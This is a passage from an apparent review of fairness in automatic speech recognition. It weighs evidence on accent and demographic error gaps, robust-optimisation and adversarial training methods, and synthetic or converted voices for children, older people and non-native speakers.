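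The results for the other six datasets are weak evidence that nothing changed. With only 16 systems, a rank correlation must be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so a slow decline could go unnoticed. Choosing the accent with the most errors also tends to exaggerate the gap, as Lum and colleagues showed for any comparison of extreme groups.

Error rates for minority accents also fluctuated more. Metzger and colleagues took every pair of systems in which the newer one did worse and averaged the increases. On one set of sentences, the average increase was 14.1 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, and 2.7 points for mainstream Americans. The largest increase for the Nkore speakers was 65 points, between a version of Whisper and Meta's MMS. Part of this contrast is expected, because a high error rate can change more than one close to zero.

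Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, so a poor result in English does not show that progress in English stopped. Metzger and colleagues defend comparing such different systems by saying that they aim to describe the whole field, not to rank training methods. That is reasonable, but the study cannot show what happens when one developer enlarges one model. It also tests only accent, so the results may not hold for age or class.

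### Benchmark choice as language policy

Metzger and colleagues blame the gap partly on how developers test their systems. The technical reports for the 16 recognisers describe 61 evaluations on English. Mainstream American English was always included, but only 12 evaluations used a test set designed to cover several accents.

A benchmark can work like a regression test in software, which checks that a new version has not broken something that used to work. A developer who always tests on American English but never on Vietnamese-accented English will notice if a new model gets worse at the first, but can release one that is much worse at the second without knowing. Metzger and colleagues therefore call the choice of benchmarks a de facto language policy. Every new system has to handle American English well, although nobody has officially declared it the standard.

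Bigger and more multilingual benchmarks do not necessarily help. FLEURS, a widely used multilingual test, contains recordings of native speakers of each language, and its English speakers appear to be mainstream American. Common Voice includes many accents, but the reported MMS results are for the whole multilingual collection, where minority accents of English hardly affect the average.

The explanation is plausible and would apply equally to a benchmark with no children or working-class speakers. But the study did not compare developers who test on many accents with those who do not, so it has not shown that better benchmarks would narrow the gap.

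### Have errors fallen anyway?

People who favour larger models can reply that users care about how many of their own words a system gets wrong, and that this number has fallen. The best evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes within one family. Ginjala and colleagues give these word error rates, by ethnicity on Fair-Speech and by accent on Common Voice:

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Indian accent | US accent |
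|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 17.6% | 11.5% |
| Whisper-medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 12.9% | 10.6% |

In all three families, the larger models made fewer errors with Black speakers. Within Whisper, the gap between Black and White speakers fell from 8.1 points to 0.8. The second figure is probably too low, because Veliche and colleagues found much lower error rates for White speakers on the same collection. By their figures, the gap still fell considerably, from 12.5 points with Whisper-small to 5.5 with Whisper-large-v2.

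Larger models did not work better for all speakers. The largest of the three Whisper models did worse than the smallest with Indian accents, because it added so many words that nobody had said. The larger Granite model did worse than the smaller one with both Indian and American accents.

Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, conclude that larger models make inequality worse. They tested ten models on native and non-native speakers of English. On a passage that everyone read aloud, the smallest Whisper had an error rate of 3.6% for native speakers and 11.9% for non-native speakers, while Whisper-large had 0.9% and 4.2%. The gap fell from 8.3 points to 3.3, but the ratio rose from 3.3 to 4.7, and Roll and Graham base their conclusion on the ratio. For someone who needs captions or dictation, the number of wrong words matters more, and by that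 standard the larger model is better for both groups.

Mojarad and Tang found that larger or better-trained models had lower error rates overall for speakers of African American English, but that the extra errors linked to a dropped consonant or a missing "is" did not consistently decrease.

Adding speech from the affected group helps more directly, though it requires recordings. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates tutors' teaching from automatic transcripts. Black tutors showed higher-quality teaching talk in human transcripts, but this pattern was not evident in automatic ones. Fine-tuning the recogniser on Black speech reduced the bias and its effect on the ratings but did not eliminate either.

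### Minimising the worst group's loss

Engineers can also keep the same recordings and change what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on photographs, minimises the highest group loss instead:

minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss on group g)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and g for a group. In the earlier example, where two groups supply 95% and 5% of the speech, this would lower the smaller group's error rate by 18 points and raise the larger group's by 2.

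In practice, each group has a weight q, and the weights add up to 1. After measuring each group's loss L, the program updates the weights:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η × L_g) / Σ [q_h × exp(η × L_h)]

The sum runs over all groups h, and η controls how fast the weights change. A group with a high loss gains weight, so it has more influence on the next training steps. The method needs a group label for every training recording.

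### Why utterance length misleads the method

Group DRO works only if a higher loss means worse recognition. This is often untrue with CTC, which predicts a letter or a blank for each slice of sound. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct transcript. To calculate that probability, the program multiplies one probability per slice for each way of fitting the transcript to the sound, then adds up the results. The total is usually smaller when there are more slices, so longer recordings usually have a higher loss.

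In a simplified example, the transcript fits the recording in only one way, and the network gives the right symbol a probability of 0.99 in every slice. The loss is then about 1 for a recording of 100 slices and about 5 for one of 500, although the network is equally accurate on both.

In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found this problem when they trained recognisers on several languages. Spanish had many long recordings and therefore a high loss, so group DRO gave it extra weight even though it was among the best-recognised languages. With sociolects, group DRO could likewise give more weight to older people who speak slowly, because their recordings are long, and less to children who answer in single words, even though short recordings are often the hardest to recognise.

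Dividing the loss by the length did not solve the problem. Some groups also have a high loss for reasons that training cannot remove, such as poor audio quality. Their weight rises at every update until the other groups have almost no influence on training.

CTC-DRO makes two changes. It fills each training batch with recordings from one group until they reach a fixed total length, about 50 seconds in these experiments, and adds up their losses. It also slows the growth of weights that are already large:

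q_g ← q_g × exp(η × L_g / (q_g + α)) / Σ [q_h × exp(η × L_h / (q_h + α))]

If α is 0.1, the program divides the loss of a group with a weight of 0.1 by 0.2, and the loss of a group with a weight of 0.9 by 1. The same loss therefore affects the smaller weight five times as much as the larger one.

Bartelds and colleagues tested this on two pretrained models, MMS and XLS-R, and several sets of six languages. The table shows character error rates from the tests with an hour of training speech per language, for the set in which CTC-DRO gave the largest improvement for the language with the highest error rate. Rates can exceed 100% because characters that a model wrongly adds also count as errors.

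| Training | MMS, worst language | MMS, average | XLS-R, worst language | XLS-R, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0% | 26.0% | 114.8% | 29.9% |
| Group DRO | 62.2% | 29.2% | 92.9% | 36.8% |
| CTC-DRO | 57.5% | 24.3% | 71.5% | 23.8% |
| CTC-DRO without equal lengths | 84.6% | 29.5% | 115.2% | 50.6% |
| CTC-DRO without slower weights | 102.1% | 97.9% | 194.2% | 61.4% |

In all 14 combinations of model and training data, CTC-DRO reduced the error rate for the worst-performing language, by up to 47.1%. It also reduced the average error rate in all but one. Plain group DRO raised the average error rate in all 14 and raised the rate for the worst-performing language in half of them.

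CTC-DRO therefore made recognition little or no worse for the other groups, but this may not hold for sociolects. These models did so badly with some languages that they had a lot of room to improve, whereas two sociolects of one language may differ by only a few points. Each language was tested on only ten minutes of speech. The method would also do little for a group whose recordings the model had memorised, as happened with Sagawa and colleagues' photographs.

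### Fairness-prompted fine-tuning

Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, applied group DRO to accents. Despite the name, the method involves no written prompts. It combines the ordinary average loss with the worst group's loss and two smaller terms:

total loss = average loss + worst-group loss + 0.06 × SD + 0.01 × IRM

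SD, or spectral decoupling, penalises extreme scores and so discourages overconfidence. IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, favours patterns that predict the words equally well in every group. Swain and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper and SeamlessM4T on EdAcc, a collection of conversations in English, and compared 26 accent groups. The gap in the table is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, in percentage points:

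| Fine-tuning | Whisper-large, average | Whisper-large, gap | SeamlessM4T-large, average | SeamlessM4T-large, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.7% | 30.1 | 29.4% | 43.3 |
| Group DRO | 33.3% | 37.6 | 28.1% | 36.0 |
| SD | 35.7% | 31.5 | 26.3% | 28.5 |
| IRM | 38.3% | 53.2 | 32.8% | 48.6 |
| Combined | 24.1% | 30.8 | 27.1% | 37.6 |

The combined method lowered the average error rate of both models, but it is doubtful that it made Whisper fairer. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it widened the gap in four of the five Whisper sizes and narrowed it in Whisper-medium and both sizes of SeamlessM4T. The whole collection has only 40 hours of speech for 26 groups, so chance could also have a large effect on the gap. The method needs an accent label for each speaker in training.

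Swain and colleagues also report that their method cut Whisper-large's original error rate by 58.7%. Most of that reduction came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the original error rate looks too high. They report 67.8% for the unmodified Whisper-small, whereas *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All* (ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues, 2025) reports about 30% for the same model on the same collection.

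### Reweighting recordings

A simpler method gives some recordings more weight, or uses them more often, without constantly recalculating which group is worst. Dheram and colleagues grouped Amazon's speakers by ZIP code and used this method to narrow the relative gap between the best and worst groups by 17.9%. Telling the model which group a speaker belonged to narrowed the gap by 31.6%. Neither method significantly reduced accuracy for the best group.

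In *Debiased Automatic Speech Recognition for Dysarthric Speech via Sample Reweighting*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2023) weighted each recording separately. They estimated how much training on it would reduce the bias against people with dysarthria, and gave more weight to the recordings that would help most. Recognition improved for these speakers without getting worse for healthy ones.

### Removing information about the group

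Adversarial training takes the opposite approach to telling the model a speaker's group. It tries to make the encoder represent everyone's speech so similarly that nobody could tell the group from the result. One part of the network learns to separate the groups, and a step called gradient reversal adjusts the encoder in the direction that makes this harder:

change in encoder = −η × (gradient of speech loss − λ × gradient of group loss)

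The gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The minus sign before λ reverses the gradient in that term, so the encoder learns to represent speech better while revealing less about the speaker's group.

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FairASR*, used this method on Fair-Speech with labels for age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. Adding the adversarial part to the training reduced the relative gap from 53.3% to 48.9% for ethnicity and from 19.7% to 15.4% for income. For age and gender, the gap fell by one percentage point or less.

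But the error rate rose for 16 of the 18 groups, so a company that adopted this method would get worse transcripts for nearly all its customers despite a better fairness score. The rate rose from 8.9% to 9.5% for Black speakers and from 5.1% to 5.4% for White speakers, so the gap between them grew slightly in percentage points. The income gap shrank mainly because high earners' error rate rose most, from 5.8% to 6.4%.

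A likely reason is that information about the group can be useful. For example, an encoder that detects that a speaker is a child can account for the higher resonances of each vowel. Dheram and colleagues' results are consistent with this, and in Herron and colleagues' tests the bias remained after fine-tuning designed to erase the speaker's identity.

### Counterfactual training

A recogniser is counterfactually fair if it would produce the same transcript had the speaker belonged to another group. To train for this, engineers need each sentence in two versions that differ only in the voice. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), a literature review, describes an early experiment by Sarı and colleagues. They used software to change the voice while keeping the words, and trained the recogniser to treat both versions alike. In one form, roughly:

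total loss = loss on original + loss on changed version + λ × (difference between the two losses)

Swain and colleagues used two other forms of the method, one matching the recogniser's output probabilities and the other matching the probabilities it gave to the correct characters. They report that the method reduced the variation in character error rates between groups.

ElGhazaly and colleagues tested a related method on Whisper-small. They converted each Fair-Speech recording to a voice of the other gender, then trained the model to represent the two versions similarly and different sentences differently. The weight α sets how much this counts compared with ordinary training. They also tested the models on CognoSpeak, British interviews with people with and without cognitive impairment:

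| Fine-tuning | Fair-Speech, women | Fair-Speech, men | CognoSpeak, women | CognoSpeak, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 15.2% | 20.1% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 8.4% | 43.6% | 42.2% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 5.7% | 10.1% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Converted voices added | 5.5% | 9.9% | 17.6% | 18.7% |
| Paired voices, α = 0.05 | 5.2% | 9.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% |
| Paired voices, α = 0.2 | 5.6% | 10.1% | 19.3% | 20.8% |

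On Fair-Speech, every method reduced errors for both men and women, so the gap narrowed without making recognition worse for women, who already had fewer errors. Ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the gap most but doubled the error rate on the interviews. ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that the method that looks fairest on familiar data can fail on other data.

The two models that failed on the interviews may have done so because of their learning rate rather than the choice of method. Their learning rate was 100 times as high as that of the other three, so each training step changed them far more. The other three gave similar results on Fair-Speech, so the paired voices had no clear advantage over using equal numbers of men and women.

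Counterfactual training needs labels for whichever trait the software changes, and it helps only with differences the software can change. A converted recording of a Newcastle speaker saying "me life" still contains the words "me life", so the method cannot teach a recogniser grammar or vocabulary that is missing from its training data.

### Training without group labels

Few speech collections record speakers' class or occupation, but software can group speakers by voice when these labels are missing. In *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering* (2023), a speaker-identification model converts each recording into a list of numbers, and an algorithm clusters similar recordings. The recogniser receives the cluster as extra information during training but does not have to find it when transcribing.

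Meta's *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition* reports a 10% relative improvement across groups defined by age, gender, ethnicity and native language. But if every group's error rate falls by the same 10%, the ratios between groups stay the same. The paper also reports that location and self-described ethnicity were poor predictors of how people sound.

Jahan and colleagues combined clusters with adversarial training in a method called DARe. They inserted a module between the part of a recogniser that extracts features from the sound and the rest of the system. The module separates what a person says from information about the speaker's group, and adjusts how much each recording counts in training. They tested DARe on wav2vec 2.0, Whisper-small and a small model called SEW, using natural conversations between people who had described their own backgrounds. Racial fairness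 improved significantly in a regression based on error counts, although the method used no racial labels.

A statistically significant improvement can still be small, and it may not come from fewer errors for the worse-served group. Voice clusters may also miss some sociolects, because two people with similar voices can differ in class, grammar and vocabulary, and a cluster could reflect the microphone more than the speaker. Developers still need labelled speakers to check whether a gap has narrowed, but labelling a few hundred people for a test is much easier than labelling everyone in a training collection.

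## Can converted and synthetic voices replace missing recordings?

Converted and synthetic voices can replace some missing recordings, but they help a recogniser less than real speech from the same group. They work best when the words they speak match what the group says. Most of the evidence concerns children, older people and non-native speakers.

### How software makes the extra speech

Voice conversion starts from an existing recording and changes whose voice it seems to be in. AGAIN-VC, the program that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating bias against non-native accents*, used for Dutch, has an encoder that splits a recording into two sets of numbers, one for the voice and one for what the person says. During training, a decoder learns to rebuild the spectrogram of speaker A's recording from both sets:

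decoder(content of A, voice of A) ≈ recording of A

To convert the recording, engineers replace the voice numbers with those of speaker B:

decoder(content of A, voice of B) = A's sentence in B's voice

Another network then turns the new spectrogram into sound. The words stay the same, so the old transcript still fits.

In voice cloning, a synthesiser takes a written sentence and a few seconds of someone's speech, and produces the sentence in that person's voice. "Zero-shot" cloning does this without first training the synthesiser on that person's speech.

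Voice conversion and voice cloning add training data without new recordings, but both depend on existing ones. Conversion needs speech to convert, and cloning needs a clip of each voice.

### Cloning children's voices

In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) tested voice cloning at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology. They used two collections of recordings of children speaking English, one of children aged 7 to 12 telling stories about pictures and the other of pupils in grades 3 to 5 talking to a science tutor.

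From each collection they chose 80 children and took one clip of about four seconds per child. A synthesiser called OmniVoice then read transcripts in these voices, about 200 sentences per child. Goodarzi and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-small on different mixtures of real and cloned speech and tested it on real children. Most of these error rates have a margin of error of about one point:

| Fine-tuning data | Test on stories | Test on tutoring |
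|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| Real stories | 8.8% | 21.7% |
| Clones: story voices, story text | 16.4% | 21.0% |
| Real stories and their clones | 9.2% | 20.6% |
| Clones: tutoring voices, story text | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| Clones: story voices, tutoring text | 24.5% | 20.6% |
| Real tutoring | 17.7% | 14.6% |
| Clones: tutoring voices, tutoring text | 26.5% | 19.0% |

The first three rows show how much clones help when the recogniser gets no real child speech for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clones lowered the error rate on stories by 3.4 points, compared with 11.0 for real recordings, so clones gave about 31% of the improvement that real recordings did. The text was nearly the same in both cases, so most of the remaining 7.6 points must come from differences in the sound.

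Even the 31% relied on real recordings, because the synthesiser read transcripts of what the children had said. A team with such transcripts will usually have the recordings too.

Adding clones to the real stories gave 9.2%, no better than the real stories alone, probably because the clones used children's voices and sentences that were already in the training data.

Two further comparisons separate the effects of voice and text. Replacing the story voices with tutoring voices raised the error rate on stories by 1.3 points, within the margin of error. Replacing the story text with tutoring text raised it by 8.1 points, to 24.5%, worse than with no fine-tuning. Goodarzi and colleagues conclude that matching the text matters more than matching the voice. On the tutoring test the two effects were closer, at 2.7 points for the text and 1.6 for the voices.

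The combination of unfamiliar text and synthetic sound seems to have raised the error rate above 19.8%. The text cannot be the only reason, because real tutoring recordings contain the same kind of text, yet they lowered the error rate on stories to 17.7%, while clones based on them raised it to 26.5%. Overfitting may also have contributed, since training could use each clone up to 16 times but each real tutoring recording only three or four times.

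Real recordings did not transfer well either. Fine-tuning on real recordings of stories lowered the error rate by 11 points on stories but only half a point on tutoring, so much of the gain on stories must have come from learning that task and its recording conditions rather than children's speech in general.

The number of voices made little difference. With 16,000 cloned sentences in total, five voices gave an error rate of 17.4% on stories and eighty gave 17.0%. Two runs with apparently identical settings gave 16.4% and 17.0%, so a difference this small may be due to chance. No run used adult voices to read the stories, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the children's voices and how much from their words.

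### Adults reading children's words

Jacobs, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives*, came closer to answering that question. They wanted to transcribe stories told by South African children aged 4 and 5, and allowed themselves only five minutes of transcribed child speech in each language. They then added adult speech of two kinds. One was over 50 hours of people reading mostly government documents. The other was half an hour of one adult reading transcripts of the children's stories. They also converted both kinds to the voices of British children. The table gives word error rates for Whisper-medium:

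| Added to five minutes of child speech | Afrikaans | isiXhosa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4% | 80.4% |
| Adults reading documents | 42.6% | 73.9% |
| Adults reading documents, converted | 42.3% | 74.7% |
| One adult reading children's stories | 33.7% | 70.2% |
| The same, plus converted copies | 31.6% | 68.1% |

Converting the adult's voice improved recognition by about two points, and only when the adult was already using the children's words. The words mattered far more than the conversion, since half an hour of stories in an unconverted adult voice cut the Afrikaans error rate by 13.7 points. Converting the five minutes of child speech to other children's voices made no difference. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from learning the language of the stories.

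They also trained a model on the adult's readings and converted copies, with no child speech. Its error rate in Afrikaans was 53.9%, compared with 88.1% for unmodified Whisper. In isiXhosa it was 76.1%, which was lower than after training on the five minutes of child speech. Training on about four hours of real child speech worked much better, with error rates of 18.3% in Afrikaans and 50.9% in isiXhosa.

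Conversion between children can work when there is more speech to convert. In *Improving child speech recognition with augmented child-like speech*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used training data that included 7.4 hours of Dutch children's speech. The recogniser's error rate on six other children was 12.3%. Adding copies in German children's voices lowered it to 9.1%. Converting Dutch teenagers' speech to the same German voices gave 12.6%, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the lack of child language in the teenagers' speech. The South African team may have found no benefit because five minutes of speech contains few different words to repeat in new voices.

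The Dutch team also trained a recogniser only on adults and teenagers, and it got 32.7% of the children's words wrong. Adding teenagers' speech converted to German children's voices reduced this to 30.8%, but simply raising the teenagers' pitch reduced it to 26.0%. Using real recordings of Dutch children reduced it to 12.3%.

### Rewriting the text for older people

If words matter so much, engineers can try to generate suitable ones. In *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR*, the language model GPT-5 rewrote each transcript as a sentence "frequently used by elderly people". A synthesiser then read the results in eight older voices. The researchers added this speech to real recordings of people aged 70 or over and fine-tuned Whisper large-v3:

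| Training | English, WER | Korean, CER |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Cloned voices, no new text | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Cloned voices, ordinary rewriting | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Cloned voices, "elderly" rewriting | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The steps separate the effects of the voices, new text, and text meant to suit older people. Each step improved the results, but the last improvement is hard to interpret in English. The speakers were Common Voice volunteers reading set sentences, so the wording did not reflect their age. The "elderly" sentences may have helped by adding variety. The English test also had only 299 sentences. If they average ten words each, the last step corrected about 15 words.

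The rewriting also produced stereotypes of how old people talk. GPT-5 tended to change "child" to "grandchildren" and began some sentences with "Back in my day". A recogniser trained on such text learns these stereotypes.

### Converted accents in Dutch

Voice conversion changes the voice but keeps the original speaker's accent, so converting native Dutch speech to a foreigner's voice would not give it a foreign accent. Zhang and colleagues (2022) wanted to improve recognition of people who speak Dutch as a second language, so they started with recordings of non-native Dutch speakers and converted them to the voices of English speakers.

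| Training data | Native, reading | Non-native, reading | Non-native, talking to a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Dutch | 24.9% | 53.7% | 60.3% |
| Plus 36 hours of real speech, 14 of them non-native | 5.4% | 21.2% | 36.5% |
| Plus converted copies as well | 4.9% | 18.8% | 34.3% |
| Plus faster and slower copies instead | 5.0% | 18.8% | 33.2% |
| Plus both kinds of copy | 4.8% | 18.4% | 32.2% |

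Nearly all the improvement came from the real recordings. Adding voice-converted copies of them helped about as much as adding copies played 10% faster and slower, which a single command can produce. The real recordings reduced the gap between native and non-native readers from 28.8 points to 15.8, and adding both kinds of copy reduced it to 13.6.

The same limit would apply to class. To produce more speech with working-class Newcastle vowels by conversion, engineers have to start with recordings of people who use those vowels.

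### Synthetic speech as a test

Synthetic speech is even less reliable for testing a recogniser than for training one. Tay and colleagues, who built the WildASR benchmark, synthesised children's speech from transcripts of real English-speaking children. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real speech. Vocabulary and grammar cannot explain the difference, because the words were identical. The synthetic speech had a childlike pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real children.

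The Fraunhofer results show how testing only on cloned speech could mislead a developer. Fine-tuning on cloned stories reduced the error rate on other cloned stories from 7.7% to 2.1%, a fall of almost three-quarters. On real children's speech, the same model's error rate fell from 19.8% to 16.4%, or by about a sixth.

Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, measured how much a synthetic test is worth. They made copies of 507 recordings of people reading Turkish sentences and ran recognisers on both versions. A synthetic test set is worth n recordings if it misjudges the true error rate by as much as a random sample of n real recordings does on average:

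average |WER on n real recordings − true WER| = |WER on synthetic set − true WER|

With one of the synthesiser's built-in voices, the error rate was off by nearly six points, so all 507 copies together were about as useful as nine real recordings. The best copies used clones of the speakers' own voices and reproduced the background noise and sound quality of the original recordings. They were as useful as 122 real recordings when tested with six recognisers, and as 70 when tested with nineteen.

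The synthesiser whose clones most resembled the speakers also best reproduced which sentences were hard to recognise, but its speech was about ten points too easy to recognise, so its clones were worth only three recordings. The volunteers were reading aloud, and Tuncer and colleagues have yet to test conversation, where clones would have more to reproduce.

### What synthesis leaves out

Some features are missing from synthetic speech because engineers remove them. Goodarzi and colleagues deleted "um", "uh" and "hmm" from the transcripts so that the synthesiser would not produce scripted hesitations. They also left out long utterances. The cloned speech was therefore more fluent than real children's speech, and it gave the recogniser no examples of the fillers that real children use.

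Engineers can put such features back. In *Data Augmentation for L2 English Speaking Assessment using TTS*, Bannò, Karanasou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite English learners' essays as speech, with hesitations, repetitions, false starts and self-corrections, and more of these for weaker learners. OmniVoice, the synthesiser in the Fraunhofer study, then turned the text into audio. Adding this audio to real training data improved two systems that grade spoken English. The team did not train a recogniser on it, and the invented hesitations may not occur where real speakers hesitate.

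Synthetic speech is also too clean. In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?*, Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser on 54 hours of telephone calls to banks. They then generated synthetic versions of the calls, using voices designed from written descriptions rather than recordings of real people. Adding all the synthetic speech to the training data left the error rate at 8.7%. Adding the echo of real rooms to that speech before training lowered the rate to 8.0%, although the speech then sounded much less natural.

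With echo added, synthetic speech could also replace 30% of the real calls without loss of accuracy, but replacing half of them raised the error rate from 8.7% to 9.3%. The clean sound of the Fraunhofer clones may be one reason adding them to real recordings did not help.

Accent is harder to restore. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech and Their Voice Clones*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three services to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 speakers with heavy regional accents. Listeners found that the accented speakers' clones resembled the originals less than the standard speakers' clones did, clearly so with two of the three services. They also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, and the improvement was larger for accented speakers. Yang and colleagues think that cloning probably weakens the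 accent. However, the listeners did not rate accent directly, and the two groups' recordings came from different collections, so recording quality may have affected the results. If the explanation is right, cloning removes some of the accented sounds that a recogniser needs to learn.

Synthesisers can do better if they have learned from the unusual speech itself. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) describes one adapted to people with dysarthria. Recognisers trained on its output came fairly close to those trained on real dysarthric speech, which still had the lowest error rates. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026), on recognising Mandarin speakers who stutter, found that varied synthetic speech could add to the benefit of real recordings even when it was not the closest match to them.

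### Which parts of a sociolect can these methods supply?

Conversion and cloning supply different things:

| Part of the sociolect | Voice conversion | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch and resonances | Yes | Yes |
| Accent | Only if the original speaker has it | Partly, and perhaps weakened |
| Words and grammar | Only those in the original recording | Yes, if the text contains them |
| Hesitations and self-corrections | Only those in the original recording | Only if someone writes them into the text |
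| Unsteady pronunciation | Only if the original speaker has it | Poorly |

Conversion alone therefore adds little besides new voices. It suits a group whose voices are rare in the training data but whose words and pronunciation already appear there.

Cloning looks more promising for professions, because much of what distinguishes their speech is vocabulary that hospitals and courts already have in writing. Tuncer and colleagues mention an earlier project in which Tuncer and a different team trained a Turkish medical speech recogniser on synthetic speech and confirmed on real recordings that it had improved.

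Class is more difficult. A synthesiser could read "me life on the telly" in the voice of a Newcastle pensioner, which would help a decoder learn the wording. But it might pronounce "life" as a newsreader would, and engineers would need real Newcastle recordings to test whether the training had helped.

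## Can a recogniser adapt to the person speaking?

A recogniser can adapt to the person speaking, sometimes from the first sentence, but the gains are usually modest. Adaptation can alter the sound before recognition, give the recogniser information about the voice, change some of its weights, supply example recordings or make particular words more likely. Most of these methods help more with pronunciation than with grammar, and few studies have tested whether they narrow the gaps between groups.

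### Rescaling the frequencies

A short vocal tract resonates at higher frequencies than a long one, so software can make a child's speech resemble an adult's by rescaling the frequencies. Engineers call this vocal tract length normalisation. For a child with a 12 cm tract and a man with a 17.5 cm one, the factor is:

12 / 17.5 ≈ 0.69

This moves the child's lowest resonance from 729 Hz to about 500 Hz, where the man's is, and the higher ones in proportion.

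The software has no measurement of the speaker's vocal tract length, so it tries a range of factors on each recording and keeps the one that makes the recording best fit a statistical model of a reference voice. This requires only one recording and no transcript.

Patel and Scharenborg (2023) tested the method in *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias*. They trained a recogniser on Dutch adults, with and without rescaling, and with and without altered copies of the recordings (speeded up, slowed down or partly blanked out). These are the word error rates for reading aloud:

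| Speakers | Neither | Rescaling | Altered copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults, reading news | 9.6% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Native children | 42.9% | 38.8% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| Native teenagers | 22.1% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 17.9% |
| Native older adults | 28.1% | 27.2% | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Non-native adults | 59.0% | 58.3% | 58.8% | 56.6% |

On its own, rescaling helped children most. Adding it to the altered copies narrowed the average gap with ordinary adults from 26.9 to 25.3 points, across reading and talking to a machine. In that combination, however, it helped non-native adults as much as children, even though non-native adults have vocal tracts of adult length, so it probably also compensates for other differences, such as recording conditions.

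The youngest children might have gained more from a wider range of factors. The software searched only factors from 0.80 to 1.20, and a factor of 0.80 would lower a resonance at 729 Hz to 583 Hz, which is still 17% above the man's.

A newer approach is to learn how to process the sound during training. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) replaced Whisper's fixed spectrogram with an input stage that learns how much to amplify each frequency band, which reduced the error rate on children's speech from 13.2% to 11.1%. This stage adapts to children as a group, whereas rescaling uses a separate factor for each recording. Neither method addresses differences in the words children use.

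### Speaker vectors and speaker codes

A speaker vector is a list of numbers that summarises a voice. A separate network calculates it from a recording, and the recogniser receives it along with the sound. The recogniser can then learn to treat the same vowel differently in different voices.

The usual types of speaker vector can make recognition worse. In *MOPSA*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested three of them with a version of Whisper that they had fine-tuned on interviews with older people. The error rate was 20.4% without a vector, 20.9% with either i-vectors or ECAPA-TDNN, and 22.8% with x-vectors. In a Cantonese test, i-vectors raised the character error rate from 27.2% to 37.6%.

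One likely reason is that engineers design such vectors for tasks like checking whether two recordings come from the same person, as van Dalen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Unsupervised Adaptation of a Speech Recogniser Using Entropy Minimisation*. They instead used a speaker code, a list of 1,024 numbers for each speaker, which training adjusts together with the recogniser to improve recognition. They set the code to zero for half of the training utterances so that the recogniser would also work for unfamiliar speakers. The software can then adapt to a new user by adjusting only the code.

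Training with these codes helped even before the model adapted to any speaker. With the code still at zero, the error rate on noisy recordings with echo fell from 24.4% to 22.2%.

### MOPSA and its successor

MOPSA is designed to adapt to an older person without any earlier recordings of them. Deng and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. For each of 688 speakers in the training data, they learned a small set of prompts. These are lists of numbers that the model receives alongside the sound and the text, and they have no meaning as words.
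2. They grouped similar prompts into 50 clusters and took the centre of each as a typical prompt.
3. They trained a small network to mix the typical prompts to suit the current utterance.

If E₁ to E₅₀ are the typical prompts and w₁ to w₅₀ their weights, the mixture is:

prompt = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w₅₀E₅₀

A further layer adjusts the result slightly. A new speaker therefore gets a suitable prompt from the first utterance, without a transcript. The encoder prompts are meant to deal with the sound of the voice, and the decoder prompts with repetitions and unfinished sentences.

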